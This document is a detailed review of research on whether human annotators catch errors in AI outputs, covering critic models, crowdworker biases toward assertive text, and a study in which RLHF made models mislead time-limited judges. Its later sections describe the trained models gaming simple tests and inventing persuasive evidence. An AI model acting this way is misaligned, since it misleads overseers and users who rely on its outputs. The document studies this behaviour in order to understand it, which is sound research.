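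The experiment's conditions were harsh. The researchers looked for pairs that people would find difficult, the time limit was less than half the time reviewers in the main study typically took, and the annotators, with a median of five years of Python experience, were not necessarily competitive programmers. The ban on running code may also have mattered a great deal, because a well-chosen input can expose a bug that is very hard to spot by reading, although the annotator still has to think of the input. The experiment did not vary the time limit and the ban separately, so it can't show how much changing either would have helped. A later study that gave judges ten minutes but let them run programs bears on that question.

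The critiques produced a small improvement that was not statistically significant. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the setup favored the solver over the critic. They had to sample many solutions to find failures subtle enough to challenge people, but the critic got one attempt at each program and usually could not find the bug either. It was also an early critic, without the search procedure they later added. The result is therefore a reason for caution about critics that are no better than the annotator at finding the deciding flaw, but it is only weak evidence about much stronger critics.

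### Agreement when the bug is known

When two contractors in the study compared the same pair of critiques of low-rated ChatGPT code, they often disagreed about which was better. They agreed much more often on code with inserted bugs, where they had a description of the bug. This difference is a further hint that annotators disagree partly because they lack information, and not only because their tastes differ.

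Part of the improvement may instead have arisen because the two sets contain different code and because a description gives contractors something obvious to base their choice on. If everyone rewards the critique that mentions the known bug, agreement will rise even when the critiques differ in other ways that matter. Contractors also agreed more on whether a critique had caught the reference bug than on whether it was thorough, contained a nitpick or invented a problem. The first question is narrower, and contractors can answer it without searching the code for bugs.

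Contractors' ratings could still be biased even when they knew about a bug in the code. During training, contractors ranked AI critiques alongside their own description of a bug they had just inserted, and they typically rated their own description higher than independent raters did.

Critics trained only on comparisons about unmodified code, with no reference bugs, did much worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect that lower agreement among contractors on these comparisons produced a worse reward model, but they did not isolate that cause. The unmodified code probably also contained fewer serious bugs to learn from.

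### Answers that a rater had called flawless

Annotators can also miss problems in answers they rate highly. To look for such cases, McAleese and colleagues ran a version of CriticGPT over a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly 6% of the time.

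The 24% and 6% figures come from different samples, so they don't show that critiques make people four times as good at finding errors. The 24% is the share downgraded among "flawless" answers that the critic had already flagged as suspicious. The 6% is the share downgraded when a second person rated "flawless" answers again, apparently without any such selection. Suppose there are 1,000 "flawless" answers and the critic flags 250. Downgrading 24% of those gives 60 answers, or 6% of the total, which is no more than a second person would find without help. If the critic flags 750, the same rate gives 180 answers, or 18%. A fair test would have contractors rate the same flagged answers with and without the critique.

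Neither percentage is an error rate for the original labels. The first may include answers that a contractor marked down because of a persuasive but false criticism. The second may include answers that were fine but went to a stricter rater. It may also be far too low, because a second rater can miss the same flaw as the first. If 30% of "flawless" answers had a serious flaw and a second rater noticed one flaw in five, she would downgrade exactly 6% of the answers. The audit does establish that contractors lowered at least some top ratings after a closer look. McAleese and colleagues report that the critics identified hundreds of errors.

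### Critiques as a remedy

Before CriticGPT, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), by Saunders and colleagues, found that labelers identified more flaws when they could see a model's criticism. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but they also found more major and critical ones, and they gave the answers lower ratings. They took about as long as they did without the criticism. Most of the flaws they reported with help were based on the model's criticism, and they edited only 15.3% of the comments they used.

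CriticGPT added reinforcement learning and more realistic tasks. Contractors inserted bugs into code and ranked several critiques of it, and the researchers used those rankings to train the critic by RLHF. A search procedure then generated many candidate critiques and chose among them, with an adjustable bonus for raising more issues. The researchers used known bugs so that contractors would not simply reward the critique that sounded best, which would have introduced into the critic's training the same errors it is meant to fix.

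Contractors who started from a CriticGPT critique wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and other contractors preferred the assisted reviews about 60% of the time. The assisted reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks. The assisted contractors mainly filtered CriticGPT's comments, keeping or deleting them more often than they added new ones.

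Invented bugs remained common, and OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that they sometimes lead trainers to mislabel answers. Suppose critiques help annotators notice more real flaws, raising the share of correct labels from 60% to 80%, as extra time did in the detection model. If false criticisms then turn annotators against the correct program in a quarter of all comparisons, the share falls back to 60%.

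Critics could make preference data worse even if the error rate stayed the same. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases while introducing new, consistent ones. Different annotators make partly different mistakes, but a single critic shows all of them the same false objection. If it always flagged an unusual but correct way of handling errors, a reward model could learn to penalise that style everywhere.

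OpenAI said in 2024 that it was beginning to integrate such critics into its labelling pipeline, but the study did not test whether using them leads to a better language model. Testing this would require running RLHF with and without critiques and comparing the code that the two models write. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would improve the labels and that better labels would improve the model. They tested the first assumption directly only on the competition problems, where the critiques made no significant difference.

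### Code review and assisted labelling after CriticGPT

A year and a half later, OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) described CriticGPT as a tool for simpler tasks that "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The paper presents a newer reviewer that can read a whole repository and run code, and both abilities helped it catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms. The researchers also chose to let it miss some bugs to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time.

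The new reviewer leaves comments on 36% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Pull request authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for comments on human-written pull requests. These figures suggest the comments are often useful, but an author may accept a harmless suggestion or ignore a correct one. Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on known bugs, and it found more of them in human-written code than in code by Codex. Because people had already identified all these bugs, the test, like CriticGPT's detected set, doesn't measure whether the reviewer finds bugs that people miss.

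According to the same post, OpenAI uses automated checks to reduce errors when it trains models to write code, and sets them to catch as many potential mistakes as possible. Bugs that annotators miss probably affect such training less than they would if human preferences were the only signal. The 2024 results may now matter more for work that no program can check.

Later research on code review mostly doesn't measure how many bugs people find in model-written code. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) had ChatGPT review 179 pull requests from GitHub. ChatGPT raised many issues that the human reviewers had not, and about 40% of those were meaningful. The human reviewers may have missed them or decided they weren't worth mentioning. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about how they judge AI-written pull requests, including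 what makes them trust the code and how they verify it. Their answers can show how they review code, but not how often they overlook bugs.

A controlled experiment from late 2024, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues), is more informative about AI help. In it, 29 developers with an average of 11.4 years' programming experience wrote 72 reviews of small programs with injected problems. They could run the programs, and they worked alone, with a review by ChatGPT, or with a review that listed every injected problem and that they believed was automatic.

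Developers who received ChatGPT's review kept 89% of the issues it raised and concentrated on the code it flagged. They found more low-severity problems than developers working alone, but no more high-severity ones. Even the complete review saved no time, because developers still had to check each comment against the code. The results may not apply to bugs in ChatGPT's code, because most of the injected problems concerned maintainability rather than wrong behaviour, and people had written or adapted the programs. But they suggest that in labelling, a critique that lists three small faults may draw attention away from the one that should decide the comparison. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of AI code reviewers, cites the experiment as a reason not to trust such reviews too much.

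The evidence that AI help pulls labels towards the AI's opinion is clearer outside code. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators labelled subjective material, some of them with a language model's suggestions. Annotators who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. This shift isn't necessarily an error on subjective questions, but it would be one whenever the model was wrong about a fact or a bug.

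The way AI help is presented can limit the harm it does. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and a majority vote 80.6%, while an AI rater with a search engine reached 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

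The researchers then tried ten forms of assistance. When raters saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only its search results and selected evidence, they did better, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. A CriticGPT-style critique is closer to the first form, since it gives the AI's judgment of what is wrong. An equivalent of the second for code might be a test input and the program's output, with no comment on whether the output is correct, though Jain and colleagues studied facts, not code. As raters became more skilled with practice, the evidence alone stopped helping them, and the forms of help that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate.

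## Crowdworkers looking for factual errors in confident text

An annotator who doubts a program can try to run it, but to check a product description or a set of instructions, she has to look up each claim. The tone of the text may affect whether she does. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how many factual errors paid crowdworkers report in such text and whether an assertive tone lowers the number.

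### Ten kinds of error and one quality score

The researchers collected 900 responses to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of the responses, and the rest were reference texts from existing datasets. One group of crowdworkers marked each response for ten types of error, including factual errors, refusals, repetition, bad formatting and inconsistency (misstating something in the request). A separate group rated the overall quality of the same responses from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

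Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to predict the quality scores from the error marks. Each type of error has a weight, the number of points the score is expected to fall when that error is present. Refusals had the largest weight, while factual errors and inconsistencies had much smaller ones. Four types had zero weight, but they were the rarest, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people mind them.

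The small weight for factual errors could mean that raters were indifferent to them, that raters didn't notice them, or that the error marks were unreliable. If the first group marked the wrong responses, the regression could not connect low scores with real errors, and the weight would shrink even if raters cared a great deal about accuracy.

Inter-annotator agreement gives some support to that last explanation. The researchers measured it with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance like kappa but is more reliable when one label is rare. Agreement ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals. A reader can recognise a refusal from its first sentence, but to find a factual error she has to pick out the claims, decide which ones look doubtful and look them up. The researchers told annotators to use Google or Wikipedia, but paid them £0.60 for each pair of responses. Median earnings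 were over £13 an hour, so the typical annotator spent less than three minutes reading a prompt and two responses and checking both for every type of error.

Lack of effort is probably not the only reason for the low agreement. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes annotators with full internet access who disagreed about a statement that the pharaoh Ramesses III brought stability. He defended Egypt against its enemies, but some annotators thought that economic strains made "stability" an overstatement, and more searching might not have settled the disagreement.

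As a hidden check for random clicking, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed the crowdworkers a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers passed, rating it below its partner more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these misplaced responses as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that crowdworkers form a general impression first and let it influence their judgement of each error.

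### Assertive text and complex text

For a second experiment, the researchers generated 1,500 responses, some with hidden instructions about style. These instructions asked for an authoritative, persuasive answer; a cautious, uncertain one; technical language; or short words suitable for a child. Because such instructions can change how many errors a response contains, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and used their verdicts as gold labels. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the researchers excluded refusals from the main results.

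| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |

Crowdworkers reported too few factual errors in every condition, and the shortfall was largest for assertive text. They reported the most errors in cautious responses and the fewest in assertive ones, although the researchers found about twice as many in the assertive responses as in the cautious ones. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

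Crowdworkers also undercounted inconsistency errors, which an annotator can find by rereading the request, without a search engine or special knowledge. Lack of knowledge therefore can't fully explain why they missed errors.

Crowdworkers underestimated factual errors slightly less in complex responses than in simple ones. Hosking and colleagues found fewer errors in the complex responses, while the crowdworkers' estimates hardly changed. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought technical language might make a writer seem knowledgeable and the content seem true.

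The 300 examples were spread over five conditions, about 60 each, so the difference between 18.6% and 25.0% amounts to roughly four responses and could easily be chance. The difference between assertive and cautious text is larger, about 14 erroneous responses against 6, but those numbers are small too.

### Missed errors and false accusations

The crowdworkers' rate divided by the researchers' rate reflects combined labels, so it is not the probability that an individual annotator detects an error. In the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues collected four annotations per response and took the most common answer, averaging ties. The second had a similar setup. Under this method, an error that only one of four annotators notices is not counted. If four annotators each independently have a 30% chance of noticing an error, the combined label records about 22% of errors, close to the ratio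 of 4.3% to 20.3% in the table. The same calculation gives an individual detection probability of about 18% for assertive text and 55% for cautious text.

These estimates assume that annotators never accuse a correct response, which is unlikely. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reviewed 108 errors that crowdworkers had marked in another task and judged only 45.3% of the marks correct, even though the crowdworkers had passed a qualification test. Annotators may also make more false accusations when a response keeps admitting uncertainty, so some of their apparent vigilance towards cautious text may be unfounded. Hosking and colleagues compare overall rates, which cannot separate errors missed in assertive text from false accusations against cautious text. In preference labels, missed errors and a readiness to trust assertive text could together reverse the reward gap, as with the tidy booking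 program.

The researchers acknowledge that their gold labels are not strictly unbiased. They had predicted that assertiveness would hide errors, and assertive responses are easy to recognise, so they may have searched those responses harder. They may also have missed some errors. The models date from 2023, and newer ones probably make fewer obvious mistakes, so the error rates and the size of the shortfall may not hold today.

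### Does assertiveness raise quality scores?

Across responses, quality scores correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). The correlations don't show that people reward an assertive tone, because good responses may sound more assertive. This is more likely because raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and a complete, accurate answer is more persuasive than a poor one. Different people rated quality and assertiveness, so one person's mood couldn't link the two scores, but the raters could still share an impression of which responses were good.

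The hidden instructions provide somewhat better evidence. Assertive and complex responses received slightly higher quality scores than the baseline, and cautious ones received the lowest. But the instructions changed the content as well as the tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model under the cautious instruction replied that it knew little about it and described how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater could mark that answer down for describing the wrong drink rather than for its cautious tone.

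Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs that RLHF makes models more assertive. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, which was trained on preference scores with a simpler method. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF because the models also differ in size, data and developer.

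The annotators who marked errors also rated overall quality, and their ratings correlated more closely with the errors than the ratings of annotators who only judged quality. Asking annotators to check for errors before they choose a preferred response may therefore give factual accuracy more influence, though only for the errors they find.

### Planted errors in pairwise comparisons

Hosking and colleagues collected ratings, but reward models usually learn from choices between answers. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) asked people to choose between answers to 40 general questions, with ties allowed. GPT-4 wrote the answers in several versions, some with deliberate factual errors and some half as long, and the researchers edited them where necessary. The judges were 377 crowdworkers and 20 of what the researchers call experts, who were people with master's degrees from English-speaking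 countries.

Wu and Aji report Elo ratings, which use the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. Dividing a difference in Elo by about 174 gives the reward gap. Crowdworkers' choices gave correct answers of normal length a rating of 1091 and equally long answers with several major errors a rating of 1025. The reward gap is only 0.38, so the correct answer wins about 59% of the time if ties count as half a win. Experts' choices gave ratings of 1162 and 892, for a gap of 1.55 and a win rate of about 83%.

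Length could outweigh accuracy for the crowdworkers. They rated short correct answers at 970, below longer answers with major errors. The experts rated the short correct answers at 1029 and the longer ones at 892, though these ratings are rough because the experts judged only 200 comparisons.

Difficulty in checking probably doesn't explain the crowdworkers' near-tie, because some of the planted errors were glaring. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day as a remedy for stress. The crowdworkers may have skimmed or cared more about detail than accuracy. Crowdworkers can also vary greatly in how carefully they read. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) found that only 24% passed a simple attention check, despite a bonus for passing, and concluded that crowdworkers were unsuitable for judging longer texts when the task may be subjective. Some of the error in crowdsourced data that seems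 to depend on difficulty may therefore come from carelessness.

### Later experiments on tone and length

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of tone in *Critical or Compliant?* by varying the wording of AI explanations while keeping their content fixed. They showed each of 800 online workers one explanation of a moral judgement about an image and a short scenario, in a randomly assigned tone that was hedged ("might", "possibly"), neutral or confident ("without doubt"). Workers reported a factual or logical error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Confident wording barely changed their agreement with the judgement or their trust in the system.

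These percentages appear to include flawless explanations. Workers wrongly reported errors in 15.5% of those, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false reports. But the effect was largest for explanations that left out a necessary step, which suggests that confident wording also made real flaws harder to notice. Omissions were the hardest flaws to find overall, with workers reporting an error in 39.4% of explanations with an omission, compared with 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail. The subject was moral reasoning, so the size of the effect may differ for factual text.

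Studies of factual questions suggest that people can barely tell right answers from wrong ones when they don't know the subject. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), 301 participants estimated the probability that a model's answer was correct. They gave higher estimates when the answer expressed certainty and when its explanation was longer, but longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with only a statement of certainty, where guessing would give 50%.

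A much newer experiment produced almost the same figure. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated the accuracy of correct chatbot answers at 3.78 on average and incorrect ones at 3.63, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a correct answer would be rated higher than an incorrect one about 55% of the time.

Relying on an answer's tone is reasonable when the tone helps predict whether the answer is correct. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But if annotators favour confident answers regardless of accuracy, training on their choices could teach a model to sound sure about everything, which would make its tone uninformative.

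Sounding more certain does not always make an answer more persuasive. In a preregistered experiment with 304 participants, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) found that detailed answers in a neutral tone changed beliefs most, while emphatic ones led fewer people to switch sides. The AI's factual answers were always correct, so the experiment could not measure missed errors.

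The evidence on length is weaker. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that people correctly rejected wrong answers to reasoning questions 25% of the time when the answers were short, 54% when they were of medium length and 31% when they were long. The study had only 24 participants and seven wrong answers, two or three of each length, so differences between the questions could explain the pattern. Longer answers also contain more factual errors for annotators to find, according to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, because models exhaust their knowledge and begin to guess.

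Explanations can make wrong answers more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw a wrong answer with an explanation but no sources answered correctly 17.2% of the time, less often than those who saw no explanation. Explanations also made people more likely to accept correct answers, so the net effect depends on how often the model is right.

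Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures don't clearly support this. They asked high-school graduates to judge answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong, with 25 people in each condition. Adding an argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75%, but acceptance of wrong answers rose only from about 54% to 57%. When people saw arguments both for and against the answer, they accepted 68% of the right answers and about 47% of the wrong ones.

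## Judges under time limits, before and after RLHF

Carelessness and low pay may explain why crowdworkers miss some errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained their judges, dismissed the careless ones and paid more for correct verdicts, but the judges still made many mistakes. The researchers then trained the models with RLHF and found that people judged the new outputs even less accurately. Other researchers dispute how far this finding applies to ordinary RLHF.

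The study used two sets of problems with gold labels. QuALITY contains multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science-fiction stories. APPS contains programming problems, with 34 tests each on average. The model picked one of two answers to each QuALITY question and wrote an argument for it, and it wrote a Python program for each APPS problem. Judges saw one output at a time and gave their confidence that it was correct, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25. Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval, so a judge who answered 50% was marked wrong only when the output was correct.

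### Three minutes for a long passage

The 35 judges of the passage questions were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people and dropped those who did badly in training, especially those who always accepted the model's arguments. Each judge had three minutes per question, could see the passage, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

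Before any RLHF, the judges misjudged 42.9% of the outputs in one experiment and 40.8% in another. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and put the starting model's accuracy at about 52%. Someone who approved every answer without reading it would therefore have been wrong about 48% of the time, only five to seven percentage points more often than the judges.

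A judge cannot read such a passage in three minutes. The passages average 5,159 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 3,900 words. According to *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*, researchers long believed that people read silently at about 300 words a minute. At that speed, a judge would need 13 minutes to read an average passage. In three minutes she would read 900 words, or 23% of it, if she spent no time on the question or the model's argument.

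The detection model roughly predicts how often such a judge errs. If a single place in the passage settles the question and she reads a random 23% of the text, her detection probability is 0.23. If she guesses whenever she misses the place, she errs 38.5% of the time. This is close to the observed rates, but partly by luck, because the model leaves out two effects that push in opposite directions. Real judges can skim for promising places, which lowers the error rate, and some questions depend on more than one place, which raises it.

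Wen and colleagues used a single time limit, but other experiments on QuALITY used different ones. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the dataset, compared people who had 45 seconds with people who had no limit. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) allowed 90 seconds and tested whether arguments for both answers helped. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), allowed five minutes and let judges abstain.

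| Experiment | Time | Options | Shown with the passage | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 45 seconds | 4 | Nothing | 48% |
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 90 seconds | 2 | Nothing | 63–70% |
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 90 seconds | 2 | Quotations and arguments for both answers | 68–72% |
| Wen and colleagues | 3 minutes | 2 | A model's argument for one answer | 57–59% |
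| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | 5 minutes | 2 | Quotations for both answers | 75% (17% wrong, 8% abstained) |
| Pang and colleagues | No limit | 4 | Nothing | 91% |

The readers without a time limit helped set the gold labels, which inflates their score, but a majority vote of three new readers still reached 93.5%. Careful readers therefore agree on the answers to most of these questions, so the errors under time pressure are not differences in taste.

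Small increases in a short time limit seem to make little difference to accuracy. Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds in a pilot and found almost the same accuracy at each, with people slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90. Someone reading 300 words a minute gets through only 600 words in two minutes. Accuracy may rise steeply only once people can read most of the text, but none of these experiments tested limits between five minutes and no limit. Practice can matter more than an extra half-minute. The average accuracy of people given 45 seconds rose from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last, probably because they learned better ways to search.

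The judges with three minutes did somewhat worse than the crowdworkers with 90 seconds. One likely reason is that each judge read an argument for only one answer, and that answer was wrong about half the time. The questions may also have been harder, because Wen and colleagues paired each correct answer with the most tempting wrong one. When careful readers selected the wrong option this way for the crowdworkers' questions, the crowdworkers scored only 63%. Counting unsure judges as rejecting the output may account for some of the remaining gap.

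Labelling long texts well need not take much more time per label. Pang and colleagues estimated that readers without a time limit spent 50 to 60 minutes on a passage and its twenty questions, or at most three minutes per question, because they read the passage once for all twenty. A developer could likewise give an annotator many comparisons about one document instead of a new document for every comparison.

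### Ten minutes and a few simple tests

Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged the programs. Wen and colleagues selected them from twenty people, removing those whose answers looked like ChatGPT's and those who rejected programs because they had tested them with incorrectly formatted inputs. Each judge had ten minutes per program and could run it on inputs of their choice, unlike the OpenAI contractors who compared competition programs only by reading them.

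Before RLHF, the judges were still wrong about 31.3% of the programs. Chandna and colleagues measured the starting model's accuracy at 35%, so a judge who rejected every program would have been wrong 35% of the time, only slightly more often than the actual judges. The judges approved 29.6% of the wrong programs. Together these figures imply that they also rejected about a third of the correct ones.

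In a pilot, the judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complex inputs such as large integers. A judge who tests this way would probably approve the tidy booking program.

The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the full test suite. If their mistakes were independent, their verdicts would correlate only through the program's actual correctness, at 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The much higher figure means that they were also responding to something else in common. Performance on simple tests is a good candidate, since a rule that approved any program passing the two simplest APPS tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges, compared with 0.49 for the full suite.

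### What changed after RLHF

Wen and colleagues trained the passage model in two separate runs. One used a task-specific reward model trained on about 8,500 human evaluations of answers and arguments, taken from an earlier study of debate. The other used a general reward model trained on about 38,700 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and choose between two models' responses. They had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

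Approval rose in all three runs, while correctness barely changed. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted as correct, rose by 18 to 24 percentage points.

| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Error rate before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
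| False positive rate before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate did not rise because training removed the easy bugs from the model's programs and left the hard ones. That would make people miss a larger share of the remaining bugs, but it would also improve the programs, and the model did not become noticeably more accurate. Wen and colleagues also calculated the rate only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed cannot explain the rise either.

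The judges tried at least as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on passages both times. On programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF, an average of 558 seconds, up from 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the run, between 71% and 90% of judges made more mistakes after RLHF than before, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

The programs show most clearly how this can happen. The reward depended on two simple tests, so training could raise it by removing only the failures that simple tests expose. The judges also relied on simple tests. Before RLHF, wrong programs typically failed the first test a judge wrote; afterwards, some passed every test the judge wrote. In one example, the judge approved the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the full test suite. The judge rejected the starting model's program, which passed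 58.3%, because its clear structure made the mistake easy to find. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made them harder to check by reading.

On questions about passages, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the starting model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The starting model also sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and judges found its invented evidence more convincing. In one case the model made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the judge cited them as a reason for agreeing.

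As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with the gold labels as the reward. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flaws in the reward caused most of the effect, although the comparison is harder to interpret for passages. Rewarding only correct answers did not train the model to write good arguments, so judges often found its arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure, which counts as rejection.

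### The 2026 re-examination

Chandna and colleagues originally wanted to build on the study. When they reran the passage experiment with the general reward model, reward again rose without a rise in accuracy, but their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original starting model already answered B in 88.5% of cases. They checked the code for a reason and found that the model had hardly been shown the stories.

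The code cut each story to about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that 86% to 88% did not. That is a model's estimate, but it is plausible, because GPT-4o answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when it had the full story, and so severe a cut would remove most of the evidence. A model given only the shortened story could then do little better than guess and argue for its guess.

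The reward models had even less information. Both received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but no part of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper does not mention these restrictions. An appendix does list the reward models' inputs, and the passage is not among them, but the paper never discusses the omission, and a reader could easily assume the list was abbreviated.

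The programming experiment had a milder form of the same problem. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to read. If so, the unreadable code came partly from this limit rather than entirely from the simple tests.

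Chandna and colleagues then repaired the passage experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the model give its reasoning before its answer. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. (Their appendix gives 36% to 70%, but the improvement is large either way.)

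Chandna and colleagues also ran a version that kept the newer model and prompts but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement required access to the story. But they define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and that no longer happened. This undercuts their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the original experiment, since the text was missing here too. The newer model or the new prompts must have made some of the difference.

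According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers answered that the reward models' flaws were intrinsic to the design, because realistic human evaluation involves limited information and truncation. The first author added that the human judges in the earlier debate study had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other information to help them decide whether an argument was correct.

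The defence is partly reasonable, because hurried annotators can't check everything and real reward models often can't either. But a judge who can search the passage for three minutes has far more information than a reward model that never sees it. Annotators' time limits also don't justify hiding the story from the model that has to answer the question, since a developer would normally want that model to have all the information it needs.

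### Which findings survive

The baseline error rates remain almost entirely valid, because Wen and colleagues measured them before RLHF, gave the judges the full passage, and used gold labels that did not depend on either reward model. However, the starting model was weak and biased towards one letter, and it often supported its answers with invented evidence. Annotators might do better or worse with a stronger model, whose mistakes would be fewer but probably less obvious.

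The measurements after RLHF also hold for these particular models. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, so their work does not contradict the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. But the claim that the effect came from a standard RLHF setup no longer holds, at least for passages. The experiment supports the narrower claim that training can make wrong answers more convincing when the model can't find the right answer and the reward can't detect a wrong one.

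The programming result is more reliable. Most of the problem descriptions were complete, the reward did depend partly on correctness, and training on simple tests is directly connected to fooling judges who use simple tests. But nobody has fixed the truncation and rerun the experiment. The researchers also designed the reward to imitate hurried judges, so the experiment shows what could happen if a reward model learned exactly those judges' habits, but not whether a reward model trained on their labels would learn them.

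None of the three runs trained on labels from the judges whose errors the study measured. A direct test would collect labels from such judges, train a reward model on them with the passage or problem included, and then have people judge the resulting model's outputs.

Chandna and colleagues measured accuracy without asking people to judge the answers, so the repaired experiment doesn't show whether the remaining errors became harder to spot. They could have, even though accuracy rose. If the false positive rate rose from 47% to 70%, as it did in the original experiment, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that were wrong but still approved would fall from about 24% to 20%. Users would receive fewer undetected errors overall, but they would be less likely to catch a wrong answer by checking it.

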